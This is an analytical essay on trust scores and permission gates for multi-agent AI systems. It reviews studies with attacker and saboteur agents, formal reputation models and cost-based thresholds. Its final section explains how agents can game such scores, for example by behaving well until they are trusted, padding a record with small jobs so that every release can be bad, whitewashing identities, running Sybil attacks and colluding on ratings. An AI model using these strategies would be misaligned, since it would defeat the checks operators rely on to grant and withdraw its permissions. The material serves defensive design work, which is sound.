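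Partial dependence weakens the combined evidence almost as much as full dependence. If the copies share one answer in half of all cases and err independently in the rest, their approvals together multiply the odds that the release is safe by 6.3 instead of 64. The release then has a 41% chance of being safe, so the controller should still block it.

The copies' scores don't show any of this, because each copy is right 80% of the time in all three versions. A controller would have to record which mistakes the agents make together. Until it has enough data, it could count all agents that run on one model as one vote. This may throw away some information, but it prevents a company from raising its system's confidence just by starting more copies.

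### One stubborn agent

Discussion can make votes dependent even if the agents run on different models. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe the process with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to study how people in groups influence one another. An agent's opinion is a set of probabilities for the possible answers, and it changes in each round of discussion:

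new opinion = γ × initial opinion + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × weighted average of neighbours' opinions]

Here γ is the agent's attachment to its initial opinion, and α is its resistance to changing its current one. The weights in the average represent how much the agent trusts each neighbour.

Suppose one agent never changes its opinion and the others have no attachment to their initial opinions (γ = 0). If the group is connected, every agent ends up with the stubborn agent's opinion. Reducing its trust weight from 0.2 to 0.02 only delays this.

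Trust weights do affect the outcome if the other agents keep some of their initial opinions. Suppose six agents all talk to one another, and each ordinary agent's final opinion comes 80% from the group and 20% from its own initial view. By the paper's formula, the stubborn agent determines more than half of the group's average opinion if its trust weight is above 0.167. Equal weights would give it 0.2, which is above that threshold. If the others halve its weight to 0.1, its share of the average opinion falls to about 40%.

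The layout of the network can make trust weights useless. In a star-shaped network, all messages pass through one central agent. The outer agents receive messages only from that agent, so if it is an attacker, it has the same influence whatever its weight.

The researchers tested these predictions with six language models, on 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing the right software tool. One agent, the attacker, received a wrong answer and instructions to keep defending it. The researchers counted how often agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one, using only questions that the group answered correctly without the attacker. In groups of six, this happened in 65% of cases when the attacker was at the centre of a star, 33% when all agents talked to one another, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a star. The equation also explained between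 85% and 98% of the variation in the opinions that the agents reported over ten rounds, depending on the model and the type of question.

As a defence, Abedini and colleagues let the system's owner set the trust weights using questions whose answers the owner knows. In one version, agents answer ten warm-up questions, and each agent's weight is the square of its accuracy. In the other, all weights start at 0.5 and the owner updates them using a random 20% of the actual questions. The system shows the sender's weight next to every message, with instructions to follow the trusted agents rather than a simple majority. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

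| Model | No trust weights | Weights from warm-up questions | Weights updated along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 16% |

The paper's text describes an improvement for every model, but MiniMax did worse with weights updated during the run than with no weights. The warm-up results also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt, since an attacker that answered the ten warm-up questions correctly would get a high weight.

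Squaring the accuracy is a heuristic, but it corrects raw scores in the right direction. In the release case, it gives the security reviewer 0.81 and the other two a combined 0.72, so the controller would block the release. If a third reviewer with a reliability of 0.6 sided with those two, their total would rise to 1.08 and the release would go ahead, whereas log-odds weights would still block it by 2.20 to 1.22.

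### Learning weights from the team's results

Questions with known answers aren't always available, and Ebrahimi and colleagues designed a system that learns weights from ordinary tasks. Each agent starts with a credibility score (CrS) of 0.5. After every task, the system gives the team's final answer a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's contribution to that answer (CSc). It then updates the scores, with η setting the size of the steps:

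new CrS = old CrS × (1 + η × CSc × r)

When agents work separately, the system measures each agent's contribution by its Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It computes the reward for every subset of the team and averages how much the reward changes when a particular agent joins. A team of five has 32 subsets, and each additional agent doubles the number. If the agents talk to one another, each subset would need its own discussion, so a language model acting as judge reads the conversation and estimates the contributions instead.

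Combining the formula with Shapley values can raise the score of an agent that makes the answer worse. Such an agent has a negative Shapley value, and r is also negative when the team fails, so their product is positive. The system avoids this only if it ignores the sign of the contribution.

The judge's estimates don't have this problem, but the paper's worked examples for them don't follow the formula either. In one, the team fails and r is −1. Two agents with a contribution of 0.4 lose about 2% of their score, an agent with 0.2 stays the same, and two with no contribution gain about 2%. Under the formula, no agent should gain. The numbers fit a rule that first subtracts an equal share from each contribution, which is 0.2 for five agents. Under that rule, an agent can raise its score by contributing less than an equal share to a failure.

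The score isn't a reliability in either version. With the published formula and η at 0.1, an agent that contributes 0.2 to every success would score above 1 after 36 successful tasks without a cap. The scores can be used to compare how much agents have helped the team, but they shouldn't be used in the log-odds rule.

In the main experiments, the researchers told three of the five agents on each team to introduce subtle errors. The agents were small open models, and the larger GPT-4o mini acted as judge. The agents either communicated over six random links or were arranged in a chain ordered by credibility. The table shows how many percentage points the scores added to accuracy, compared with the same coordinating model without the scores.

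| Model and layout | School maths (GSM8K) | Maths and statistics (MMLU) | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, random links | +8 | +15 | +51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chain | +20 | +16 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B, random links | +6 | +9 | +14 |
| Mistral 7B, chain | +11 | +6 | −7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random links | +10.5 | +25.5 | +17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chain | +10 | +10 | +5 |

On a set of harder maths problems, Llama gained 7 and 15 points, and Mistral gained 5.5 and 6. The paper claims gains of 6 to 30 points for every model and task, but its own results range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51.

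Some of the gains matter less than they seem because accuracy remained low. Mistral gained 11 points on school maths but reached only 13%. With one to four adversaries on the MMLU questions, accuracy stayed near 31% with credibility scores and never exceeded 24% with simpler methods. Guessing would give about 25% on these four-option questions.

Simple majority voting beat credibility scores on school maths even though most of the voters were adversaries, which should be impossible if the adversaries are competent. According to the paper, the adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, either as a tactic or because the honest agents persuaded them. The experiments therefore provide fairly little evidence about a majority that is determined to mislead.

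The system also depends on a judge that can recognise a good answer. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on school maths fell by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini often gave full marks to computer programs that didn't work. On 50 coding problems, the team with credibility scores got 12% or 16% right, depending on the layout, while a single Llama agent got 32% before any discussion.

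Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge good enough to mark the work may be good enough to do it. The coordinator that reads the scores and writes the final answer must be trustworthy too. The invoicing company also can't tell whether it was right to approve a release until customers have used it, and it may never find out whether it was right to block one.

### Spotting the saboteur and still failing

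A negotiation may have no right answer for a reliable agent to find. A supplier's agent that holds out for a higher price is doing its job. A record of past dealings can still help if it shows which parties negotiate in good faith.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate a series of projects, such as drone deliveries in a city. Each project had five open issues with four options each, making 1,024 possible deals. Every agent had private preferences and a minimum it would accept. Four agents were honest, while the fifth had the secret goal of making the talks fail and had to hide this behind plausible objections. A deal needed four of the five votes within 15 rounds, and between 7 and 10 of the possible deals were acceptable to all the honest agents.

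The same parties met for 20 negotiations. Transcripts didn't carry over between them, but each agent kept a trust score for every other party. The researchers compared three ways of computing the score: a version of Jøsang and Ismail's Beta reputation system, a fixed list of five behaviours, and the model's own free judgement. In their main setting, 82.5% to 100% of assessments ranked the saboteur last by the fifth negotiation.

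This didn't lead to more deals. The agents improved only when they were also told how to use the scores, and even then, some did not. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal for Grok 4.1 Fast with the Beta system. The researchers ran one setting with two honest parties that bargained hard and another with only one such party.

| What the agents had | Two hard bargainers | One hard bargainer |
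|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Scores without instructions | 45.5% | 35.5% |
| The same scores, plus instructions | 49.0% | 66.0% |
| Instructions from the start | 50.5% | 68.5% |
| Instructions, but every score fixed at 0.5 | 36.5% | 49.0% |
| Instructions, but random scores | 46.5% | 55.5% |

Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its scores under the best possible instructions and the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can try every instruction, so an experiment can only give a minimum for the gap. For Grok with one hard bargainer, the gap was at least 30.5 percentage points. With two hard bargainers, the measured difference was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

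Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok but benefited less from trust scores. Its best result was a rise from 36.5% to 52.5% with one hard bargainer. When there were two hard bargainers, no kind of trust score made a significant difference.

Negotiations often fail because an honest party rejects an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. A deal can survive only one rejection, and the saboteur will almost certainly reject it. With two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores and in up to 48% of Grok's. The agent with the deciding vote usually ranked the saboteur last, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive. Some agents reasoned that the saboteur's rejection meant the deal was already lost.

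A controller could do this arithmetic itself and tell an agent when its vote is decisive. Scores that penalise opposition as if it were bad faith would be harder to fix. When Gemini used the list of behaviours, it ranked an honest party below the saboteur in about 10% of comparisons. When it voted on a proposal from a party it didn't trust, that party was usually an honest hard bargainer. The invoicing company's security reviewer could also be wrongly distrusted, because its job is to object, and any score that rewards agreement will be lower for an agent that objects.

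### The trust that models form themselves

Agents also develop trust in one another without a controller keeping scores. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured this trust by how much agents were willing to pay to check one another's work.

In the experiment, four agents play a series of escape games. Each solves one arithmetic puzzle, and the team needs all four answers to escape. An agent can spend one of its four coins to check another agent's puzzle. It can also volunteer the full password, which frees the survivors if the password is right and kills the volunteer if it is wrong. If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that determines when its answers are wrong. As a baseline, the same models play without memory of earlier games.

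| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with a partner that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

The first four models clearly learned to check less. GPT-5.4 mini's drop in checking was smaller, and the paper contradicts itself on whether it is statistically significant. Gemini Flash's drop is not statistically significant.

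Trust fell when the partner failed. After three correct games and two failures, Opus increased its checks to 2.5 per game and Sonnet to 2.9. The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, compared with 7% in the baseline. Opus and Sonnet still directed about a quarter of theirs at that partner and spread the rest over teammates that had not failed.

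Trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and the timing of the failures mattered. When the partner failed in the first two games, Sonnet later aimed 57% of its checks at that partner, compared with 24% when the failures came in the first and fifth games. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%.

Gemini Flash, which kept checking everyone, had the worst results. Its agents survived 44% of the time in games with an unreliable partner, and 99% of their deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. GPT-5.1's agents survived 84% of the time in the same kind of game. The game is designed to penalize hesitation, so the cautious model could do better in a job where mistakes do more harm than delays. The samples are also small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

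A controller's scores may conflict with how much the models themselves trust a partner. A moving average like AgentMesh's gives recent failures more weight, so after eleven games it would penalise failures in games one and five more than failures in games one and two. Sonnet and Opus did the opposite. If a controller showed them its scores, they would have two conflicting assessments of the same partner. Chen's game has no scores, so it doesn't test which assessment they would follow.

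## What a formal trust model specifies

A formal trust model has five parts, which together fix what a score means and how an operator should use it. For the invoicing company's release agent, they could look like this:

| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | The fact about the agent that the score should be close to | The probability that its next release works |
| How evidence arises | The assumed link between that fact and the recorded events | Every release has the same chance of success, and one failure doesn't make another more likely |
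| Update rule | How each new event changes the score | A formula based on past successes and failures |
| Decision rule | What the controller does at each score, and why | The threshold for releasing without a signature, derived from what a bad release costs |
| Adversary | What a dishonest party can and can't do | Other agents may lie about the release agent, but nobody can open a second account |

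Most of the scores described so far consist of an update rule and some thresholds. Nobody can check whether these scores are right, because their designers haven't said what quantity they should estimate.

This complaint predates language models. In *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), Jøsang and Ismail called most rival systems "intuitive and ad hoc" and proposed one based on statistics.

### Counting successes and failures

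The Beta system estimates the probability that an agent's next outcome will be good, using only the number of good outcomes, r, and bad ones, s. Before any evidence, it treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. An agent with reliability p produces a given record with a probability proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^s, so each outcome makes some values of p more plausible and others less. The result is a curve known as the Beta distribution, and the score is its mean:

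score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A new agent therefore starts at 0.5, as if it had already succeeded once and failed once. A first success raises the score to 0.67, and a failure on the next task returns it to 0.5.

The curve also shows how strong a conclusion the record supports. Both agents in the table below succeeded in 80% of their tasks, so the average alone doesn't distinguish them.

| Record | Bare average | Beta score | Range that contains the reliability with 95% probability | Chance that the reliability exceeds 0.9 |
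|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 successes, 2 failures | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.94 | 9% |
| 80 successes, 20 failures | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.1% |

The agent with the short record could be excellent or little better than a coin toss, while the agent with the longer record is almost certainly neither. The Beta scores alone show little of this difference, since 0.75 and 0.79 are so close. A controller needs to keep both counts, or a measure of uncertainty with the score.

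The score is the mean of the curve, not its highest point. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give a score of 0.8. They call this the most likely value, but the most likely reliability is 7/8, or 0.875, where the curve peaks. The mean is still the right number for deciding whether to allow an action, because it is the probability that the next outcome will be good.

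The controller combines reports from several agents by adding their counts, which is valid only if the reports are independent. If ten agents each forward the same log of 8 successes and 2 failures, the controller records 80 successes and 20 failures, and its estimate becomes far too certain. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) describes a case that is harder to spot, in which two advisers seem independent but both rely on the same third party, whose evidence then counts twice.

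Jøsang and Ismail also let large transactions carry more weight than small ones, which stops an agent from building a reputation on trivial sales. But the curve then no longer shows how many transactions were observed. A single release with a weight of 10 produces the same curve, and so the same certainty, as ten releases with a weight of 1.

Because agents change, the system can also give old evidence less weight by multiplying both counts by a fixed factor before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, the total weight of the evidence can't exceed 10, so a record of 80 successes and 20 failures shrinks to about 8 and 2. Even an agent that never fails can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92, so if the company set its gate at 0.95, no agent could pass.

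The weakest part of the Beta system is its treatment of adversaries. It assumes that no agent can change its identity, and it leaves whoever reads the score to decide whether to deal with an agent. Jøsang and Ismail knew of this weakness and describe three men who offered a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings because they had praised each other and made some honest sales first.

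### The same formula without the model

An update rule can use the same arithmetic as a formal trust model without specifying what its score means. Suppose a controller starts with r = 5 imaginary successes and s = 5 imaginary failures, multiplies both counts by 0.9 before adding each new event, and uses r/(r + s) as the score. If events are simply good or bad, this is exactly the moving average that Microsoft's AgentMesh toolkit applies to each of its dimensions. But AgentMesh doesn't specify which probability the average estimates. It also adds up five such averages with fixed weights, and the sum isn't the probability of anything in particular.

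The same gap appears in the negotiation experiments by Sarker and colleagues, which use the Beta formula itself. After each negotiation, a language model counted positive observations about every other party, such as a compromise that another party confirmed, and negative ones, such as withdrawing an endorsement without explanation. The Beta formula then turned these counts into an estimate of the share of a party's noted behaviour that the model will approve of, which isn't the probability that the party will accept a deal. An agent can therefore identify a saboteur from such a score and still not know how to vote.

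### Keeping doubt apart from distrust

A score of 0.5 can mean that the controller knows nothing about an agent, or that it has watched the agent fail half of a thousand tasks. Subjective logic, which Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, developed from an earlier theory of evidence, separates the two cases. It replaces the single number with three that add up to 1. In the version that matches the Beta system, they are:

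belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability the controller would assign without any evidence about this agent. The overall estimate is belief + (base rate × uncertainty), which equals the Beta score when the base rate is 0.5.

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
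| 8 successes, 2 failures | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 80 successes, 20 failures | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 500 successes, 500 failures | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

This keeps an idle agent's decaying score from being mistaken for a sign of misconduct. If the controller gradually shrinks both of the agent's counts, belief and disbelief fall and uncertainty rises, so the agent gradually becomes unknown again. The base rate sets a new agent's starting score. If nine in ten agents from a vendor turn out well, a new one can start at 0.9 with full uncertainty, and its own record will soon outweigh that assumption.

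Jøsang chooses the agent with the higher overall estimate or, if two agents' estimates are equal, the one with less uncertainty. He supports the tie-break with an experiment by Ellsberg, in which most people preferred a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. The experiment is evidence only of what people prefer, and a company might reasonably choose the more uncertain agent to learn more about it. Exact ties will also be rare, so the tie-break will seldom affect the choice.

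Wang and Singh (2007), in *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems*, object that Jøsang's uncertainty depends only on the amount of evidence and ignores whether it conflicts, so four good outcomes leave as much uncertainty as two good and two bad. They propose measuring certainty by how far the Beta curve departs from a flat line, which gives 0.54 for four good outcomes and 0.29 for two good and two bad. Certainty still rises with more evidence when the Beta score stays the same. The score is 0.7 for both 6 good outcomes out of 8 and 69 out of 98, but certainty is 0.46 in the first case and 0.70 in the second.

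They seem to be right about conflict, since the Beta curve is wider after an even split. But a controller that stores the two counts can calculate either measure at any time, so keeping the counts matters more than choosing between the measures.

### Reports from unreliable sources

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a trust model for agents that hire one another, defines an agent's trust in another as the expected probability that the other will meet its obligations. It uses the Beta formula to calculate this from the first agent's own experience. It also measures confidence, the probability that the true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, a record of 8 successes and 2 failures gives 58% confidence, and 80 successes and 20 failures give 99%. If confidence is below a set minimum, the agent asks others for their counts. Those counts may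 be wrong, so TRAVOS checks what each source said in the past.

If a source reports 80 successes and 20 failures for some agent, the report corresponds to a score of 0.79. TRAVOS divides the scale into five bands, and this report falls in the one from 0.6 to 0.8. The asking agent looks up the source's earlier reports in that band and counts how often the agents they described then succeeded or failed. From those counts, it calculates the probability that those agents' true success rate lies in the band, and uses this as the probability that the new report is accurate.

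The less accurate the report is likely to be, the more TRAVOS pulls its mean and spread back towards the uniform prior. The effect is strong:

| Probability that the report is accurate | Successes that still count | Failures that still count |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A source therefore can't gain influence by inventing a huge number of observations. An honest source also loses influence if the agents it recommends treat the asking agent worse than they treated the source. This is sensible because the source's experience is then a poor guide for the asking agent.

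The bands can make a nearly perfect source look inaccurate. Suppose a source keeps reporting 0.79 and the agents it reports on succeed 81% of the time. Its reports are off by only 0.02, but 0.81 lies in the next band, so the calculated accuracy of its reports approaches zero as evidence accumulates.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 providers and 20 sources, and compared it with a version of the Beta system that ignores reports far from the average. When some sources lied, TRAVOS's estimates were at least as accurate as the Beta version's, and they improved as the asking agent gained experience with the sources. The Beta version didn't improve, because it doesn't learn which sources lie. When all 20 sources lied, both systems did worse than always guessing 0.5, although TRAVOS was less inaccurate. When sources made only random errors, the Beta version was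 slightly more accurate at first.

The liars in this test always reported the opposite of the truth, so a record of their reports was enough to expose them. TRAVOS also assumes that agents don't change their behaviour over time, which the paper calls unsafe in many cases.

### A threshold from costs

Once a score is a probability, a company can derive a gate's threshold from what is at stake. Let G be what the company gains from a good release and L what it loses from a bad one, both compared with not releasing. If the release is good with probability p, its expected value is p × G − (1 − p) × L. This is positive when

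p > L / (G + L)

If the loss from a bad release is nine times the gain from a good one, the threshold is 0.9. The formula also gives the ratio of loss to gain that a threshold implies. The company's gate at 0.75 makes sense if that ratio is three. If AgentMesh's scores were probabilities, its threshold of 700 for writing data would imply a ratio of about 2.3 for every kind of data.

Some actions do more harm than others when they fail, so they should have higher trust thresholds. An agent may be reliable enough to correct a typo on the company's website but not to change the code that controls access to invoices, even if it is equally likely to succeed at both.

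When the possible harm is serious, an agent's track record is hardly ever long enough to meet the threshold. If exposing customers' invoices would cost a thousand times what a release earns, the threshold is slightly above 0.999, and a new agent would need 1,000 flawless releases for its Beta score to pass it. The company would do better to limit the damage a release can do, for instance by showing it to 1% of customers first, which lowers L and therefore the threshold.

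The threshold also depends on what happens to a request that the gate stops. The formula assumes that the company then gets nothing, but in the invoicing example an engineer reviews the release. Suppose a good release earns $1,000, a bad one costs $9,000, and a review costs $100 and catches every bad release. Skipping the review saves $100 but adds an expected loss of $9,000 × (1 − p), so it is worthwhile only if p exceeds about 0.989. Without the engineer, the threshold would be 0.9, so having a cheap review available makes it harder to justify letting an agent act alone.

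For one release, only the mean of the Beta curve matters, because that is the probability that this release will be good. Uncertainty becomes more important when the company grants a lasting permission, since an overestimate then affects every release until someone notices. The company could require a 95% probability that the agent's reliability exceeds 0.9. A new agent's score passes 0.9 after nine flawless releases, but the agent needs 28 to meet this stricter rule.

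### What a heavier penalty does to the number

Safety-minded designers often weight failures more heavily than successes. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that grants and withdraws agents' permissions as their scores change. DynaTrust, another system for language-model agents, also gives failures extra weight.

Nipu and colleagues keep two totals, a for successes and b for failures. Before each new event, they multiply both by γ so that older evidence counts less. A success then adds 1 to a, and a failure adds ω to b. The score is a/(a + b).

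Suppose an agent's reliability is always ρ. On average, each event adds ρ to a and ω × (1 − ρ) to b, while forgetting removes a share of 1 − γ from each. The totals level off where the two effects balance, at ρ/(1 − γ) and ω(1 − ρ)/(1 − γ). The forgetting factor cancels out of the ratio, and the long-run score is

score = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

With ω = 1, the score equals the reliability. With ω = 3, it reads lower:

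| True reliability | Long-run score with ω = 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.964 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 |

Nipu and colleagues call the result conservative because the score never exceeds the true reliability in the long run. In their simulation, the average scores came within 0.007 of the formula's values. But a gate set at 0.9 then requires a reliability of about 0.964, which allows roughly one failure in 28 tasks instead of one in ten.

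The operator might want this, but it can also happen by accident. Suppose a bad release costs the company nine times what a good one earns. The company correctly calculates a threshold of 0.9, but applies it to a score that counts each failure three times, so it counts the cost of failure twice. The penalty multiplies the loss ratio by ω, so the gate behaves as if a bad release cost 27 times what a good one earns.

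The adjustment, which makes a score cautious at a gate, does more damage when the controller uses the same score to settle disagreements. In the release dispute, a security reviewer with a reliability of 0.9 objected and two reviewers with 0.6 approved, which gave an 80% probability that the release was unsafe. With ω = 3, the scores settle at 0.75 for the security reviewer and 0.33 for the other two. If the controller treats these scores as reliabilities, it will count the two approvals as evidence against the release, because a reliability of 0.33 means a reviewer is usually wrong, and raise the probability that the release is unsafe to 92%.

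An operator who knows ω can undo the effect, at least for a stable agent with a long record:

ρ = ω × score / (1 − score + ω × score)

It would be simpler to leave the score alone and put the cost of failure into the threshold, where it belongs.

A better reason to weight failures more heavily is that they may be more informative. Suppose an honest agent fails 5% of its tasks and an agent taken over by an attacker fails 50%. One failure then multiplies the odds of a takeover by 10, while one success roughly halves them. On a logarithmic scale, a failure counts about 3.6 times as much as a success. This weight follows from testable assumptions, but the score now estimates the probability of a takeover instead of the agent's reliability, so the threshold has to change too.

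Heavy penalties also make the score fluctuate. With ω = 3 and γ = 0.9, one failure after a long flawless run lowers the score from almost 1 to 0.75, and it takes ten successes to get back above 0.9. An agent with a constant true reliability of 0.964 would therefore keep gaining and losing its permission.

### Can a heuristic score justify a threshold?

The case against heuristic thresholds can be put as a short argument:

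1. To justify a threshold, an operator must show how often actions that pass it will go wrong, or how much they will cost.
2. This requires a known link between the score and the probability that an action goes well.
3. The formula and weights of a heuristic score provide no such link.
4. So the formula and weights can't justify a threshold.

Many uses of a score need only a correct ranking, not an error rate. A company can use a ranking to hire the best of five agents, or to focus its engineers on the most doubtful tenth of releases. A gate that compares a score with a fixed value still needs an error rate, because a ranking doesn't show whether even the best agent is good enough. The ranking itself also has to be justified. In AgentMesh, an agent that breaks its security boundary at every opportunity but is otherwise perfect ranks equal to one that scores 75 out of 100 in everything, solely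 because of how the weights were chosen.

A stronger reply is that the operator can later establish how scores relate to outcomes. It could record the score before each release, wait for the outcome, and calculate how often releases went well at each score level. If 97% of releases by agents with 700 to 750 points went well, that figure can justify a threshold, however arbitrary the formula behind the points. The argument's conclusion still holds for the formula and weights alone, but if the argument fails in practice, it is because this kind of calibration gives the operator outcome data as well.

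Establishing this link takes a lot of data, though. Estimating a success rate near 90% to within two percentage points takes close to 900 independent outcomes at that level of the score. A company with one release a week won't collect that many. It also never sees how the releases blocked by the gate would have turned out, so it can't tell whether a lower threshold would have been safe. And the success rate is an average over the agents that had that score. If the mediocre all-rounders leave and the agents with perfect manners and constant breaches remain, the success rate changes even though the score is still 750.

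A formal model's thresholds are only as good as its assumptions, and language-model agents easily break the usual ones. Suppose an agent has 80 successes and 20 failures when its vendor replaces the underlying model, and its reliability drops to 0.5. After ten more tasks, half of them failures, the Beta score is still 0.77. A forgetting factor of 0.9 lowers it to about 0.59, but also limits the evidence to the equivalent of ten outcomes. A changed prompt can have the same effect as a changed model, and the controller may not be notified of either.

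Dependent evidence causes a similar problem. If an agent handles a hundred nearly identical requests, it may get most of them right or wrong for the same reason. With a correlation of only 0.1 between outcomes, the hundred outcomes provide about as much information as nine independent ones. The Beta curve would still be as narrow as if all hundred were independent, so the controller would treat the result as far more certain than it is.

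A badly fitting formal model can do worse than a heuristic score that someone has recently checked against outcomes, and its mathematics may make people trust it more than they should. But a formal model states its assumptions, so people can examine them. The company knows to reset or discount the record after the vendor announces an update if the model assumes a stable agent, and not to count a hundred copies of one task as a hundred tests if it assumes independent outcomes. With a plain weighted sum, it's unclear what would count as a violated assumption.

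### What current scores supply

Few trust scores have all five parts, and even the formal ones tend to stop before the decision.

| Score | Quantity estimated | How evidence arises | Update rule | Decision rule | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentMesh (Microsoft) | Not stated | Lists events, but not how they depend on reliability | Moving averages and five weights | Fixed tiers and thresholds, without a derivation | Left mostly to separate controls |
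| Credibility scores (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | Past contribution to the team's results | Rewards and contributions, often from a judge model | Multiplication after each task | A coordinator weighs answers by score | Agents that introduce subtle errors |
| Warm-up weights (Abedini and colleagues) | Accuracy on questions with known answers | Ten test questions | Square of the accuracy | Agents see the weights and instructions to follow them | One agent that defends a wrong answer |
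| Beta scores in negotiation (Sarker and colleagues) | Share of behaviour that a model approves of | A model's reading of the transcript | Beta formula with forgetting | Instructions in some settings, none in others | One hidden saboteur |
| Beta system (Jøsang and Ismail) | Probability of a good outcome | Independent feedback | Beta formula | Left to the user | Assumes fixed identities |
| TRAVOS (Teacy and colleagues) | Probability of meeting an obligation | Stable behaviour, outcomes either good or bad | Beta formula with discounted reports | When to ask others; otherwise prefer the most trusted | Sources that lie or make random errors |
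| Trust-Gated Capability Control (Nipu and colleagues) | Reliability on several kinds of check, lowered by the penalty | Noisy but informative checks | Beta formula with forgetting and heavier failures | Thresholds that the operator chooses | An agent that behaves well until it has earned permissions |

None of these systems derives its thresholds from costs, although that step is the easiest to add once the score is a probability. A company usually has at least a rough idea of what a bad release would cost it. It knows much less about what an agent will do after learning how the score works, and most of the adversaries in the table follow a script that doesn't depend on the scoring rule.

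## How agents game trust scores

An agent games a trust score when it gets a better score than its conduct deserves, or earns a good score honestly and then takes advantage of it. An adaptive adversary knows or learns the scoring rule and deliberately exploits it. Gaming can also be unplanned, since a company that keeps whichever version of an agent scores highest may end up with one that is mainly good at getting high scores.

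Every scoring rule makes assumptions about agents, and each of the strategies below makes one of them false.

| Strategy | What happens | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a record | An agent behaves well until it has earned a permission, then misuses it | An agent's reliability stays the same |
| Value imbalance | An agent does small tasks well and large ones badly | Success at one task predicts success at another |
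| Reputation lag | An agent misbehaves before the evidence reaches its score | The score is up to date |
| Whitewashing | An agent drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one | A record follows the party that earned it |
| Sybil attack | One party creates many identities to gain influence that the system grants per identity | Each identity is a separate party |
| False or collusive ratings | Raters praise their partners or run down their rivals | Ratings honestly describe real dealings |
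| Optimising the signal | An agent improves what the system measures without improving its conduct | The measurement tracks the conduct |

### Spending a good record

A seller about to leave a market has no further use for its reputation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 finding by Cabral and Hortaçsu that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before the sellers left the site.

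The more weight a trust score gives to old behavior, the more bad actions an agent with a good record can take before it loses permission to act alone. Suppose the invoicing company lets its release agent act alone at a Beta score of at least 0.9. After 80 flawless releases, the agent scores 0.99, and the gate would let through nine bad releases in a row before the score fell below 0.9. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the same record would score about 0.92 and the first failure would lower it to 0.83, so the gate would let through only one bad release.

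But forgetting also lets the agent regain permission quickly. If small jobs such as correcting typos count towards the same score, seventeen good ones bring the score back to 0.9. An agent that did seventeen small jobs between releases could therefore make every release bad and still pass the gate each time, with an overall success rate of 94%. A separate score for releases would prevent this, and Jøsang and Ismail's heavier weights for large transactions would at least slow the recovery.

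No scoring formula can account for an outcome that nobody knows about yet. If an agent makes a release every week and a flaw takes a month to surface, about four more releases go out before the score reflects the flaw. A company could instead limit how many releases with unknown results it allows at one time.

### A new name, or many

An agent can raise its score by whitewashing, which means returning under a new name, whenever newcomers start with a higher score than it has now. AgentMesh gives newcomers 500 points, so an agent with 300 would gain 200 this way if its owner could register a new name freely. A lower starting score removes the gain but also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

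In a Sybil attack, one attacker uses many identities, for example by inventing ten reviewers to outvote three real ones. Two real agents from different companies can also produce false ratings by agreeing to praise each other. Checking that each reviewer belongs to a separate company would stop the invented reviewers but not the agreement between real ones.

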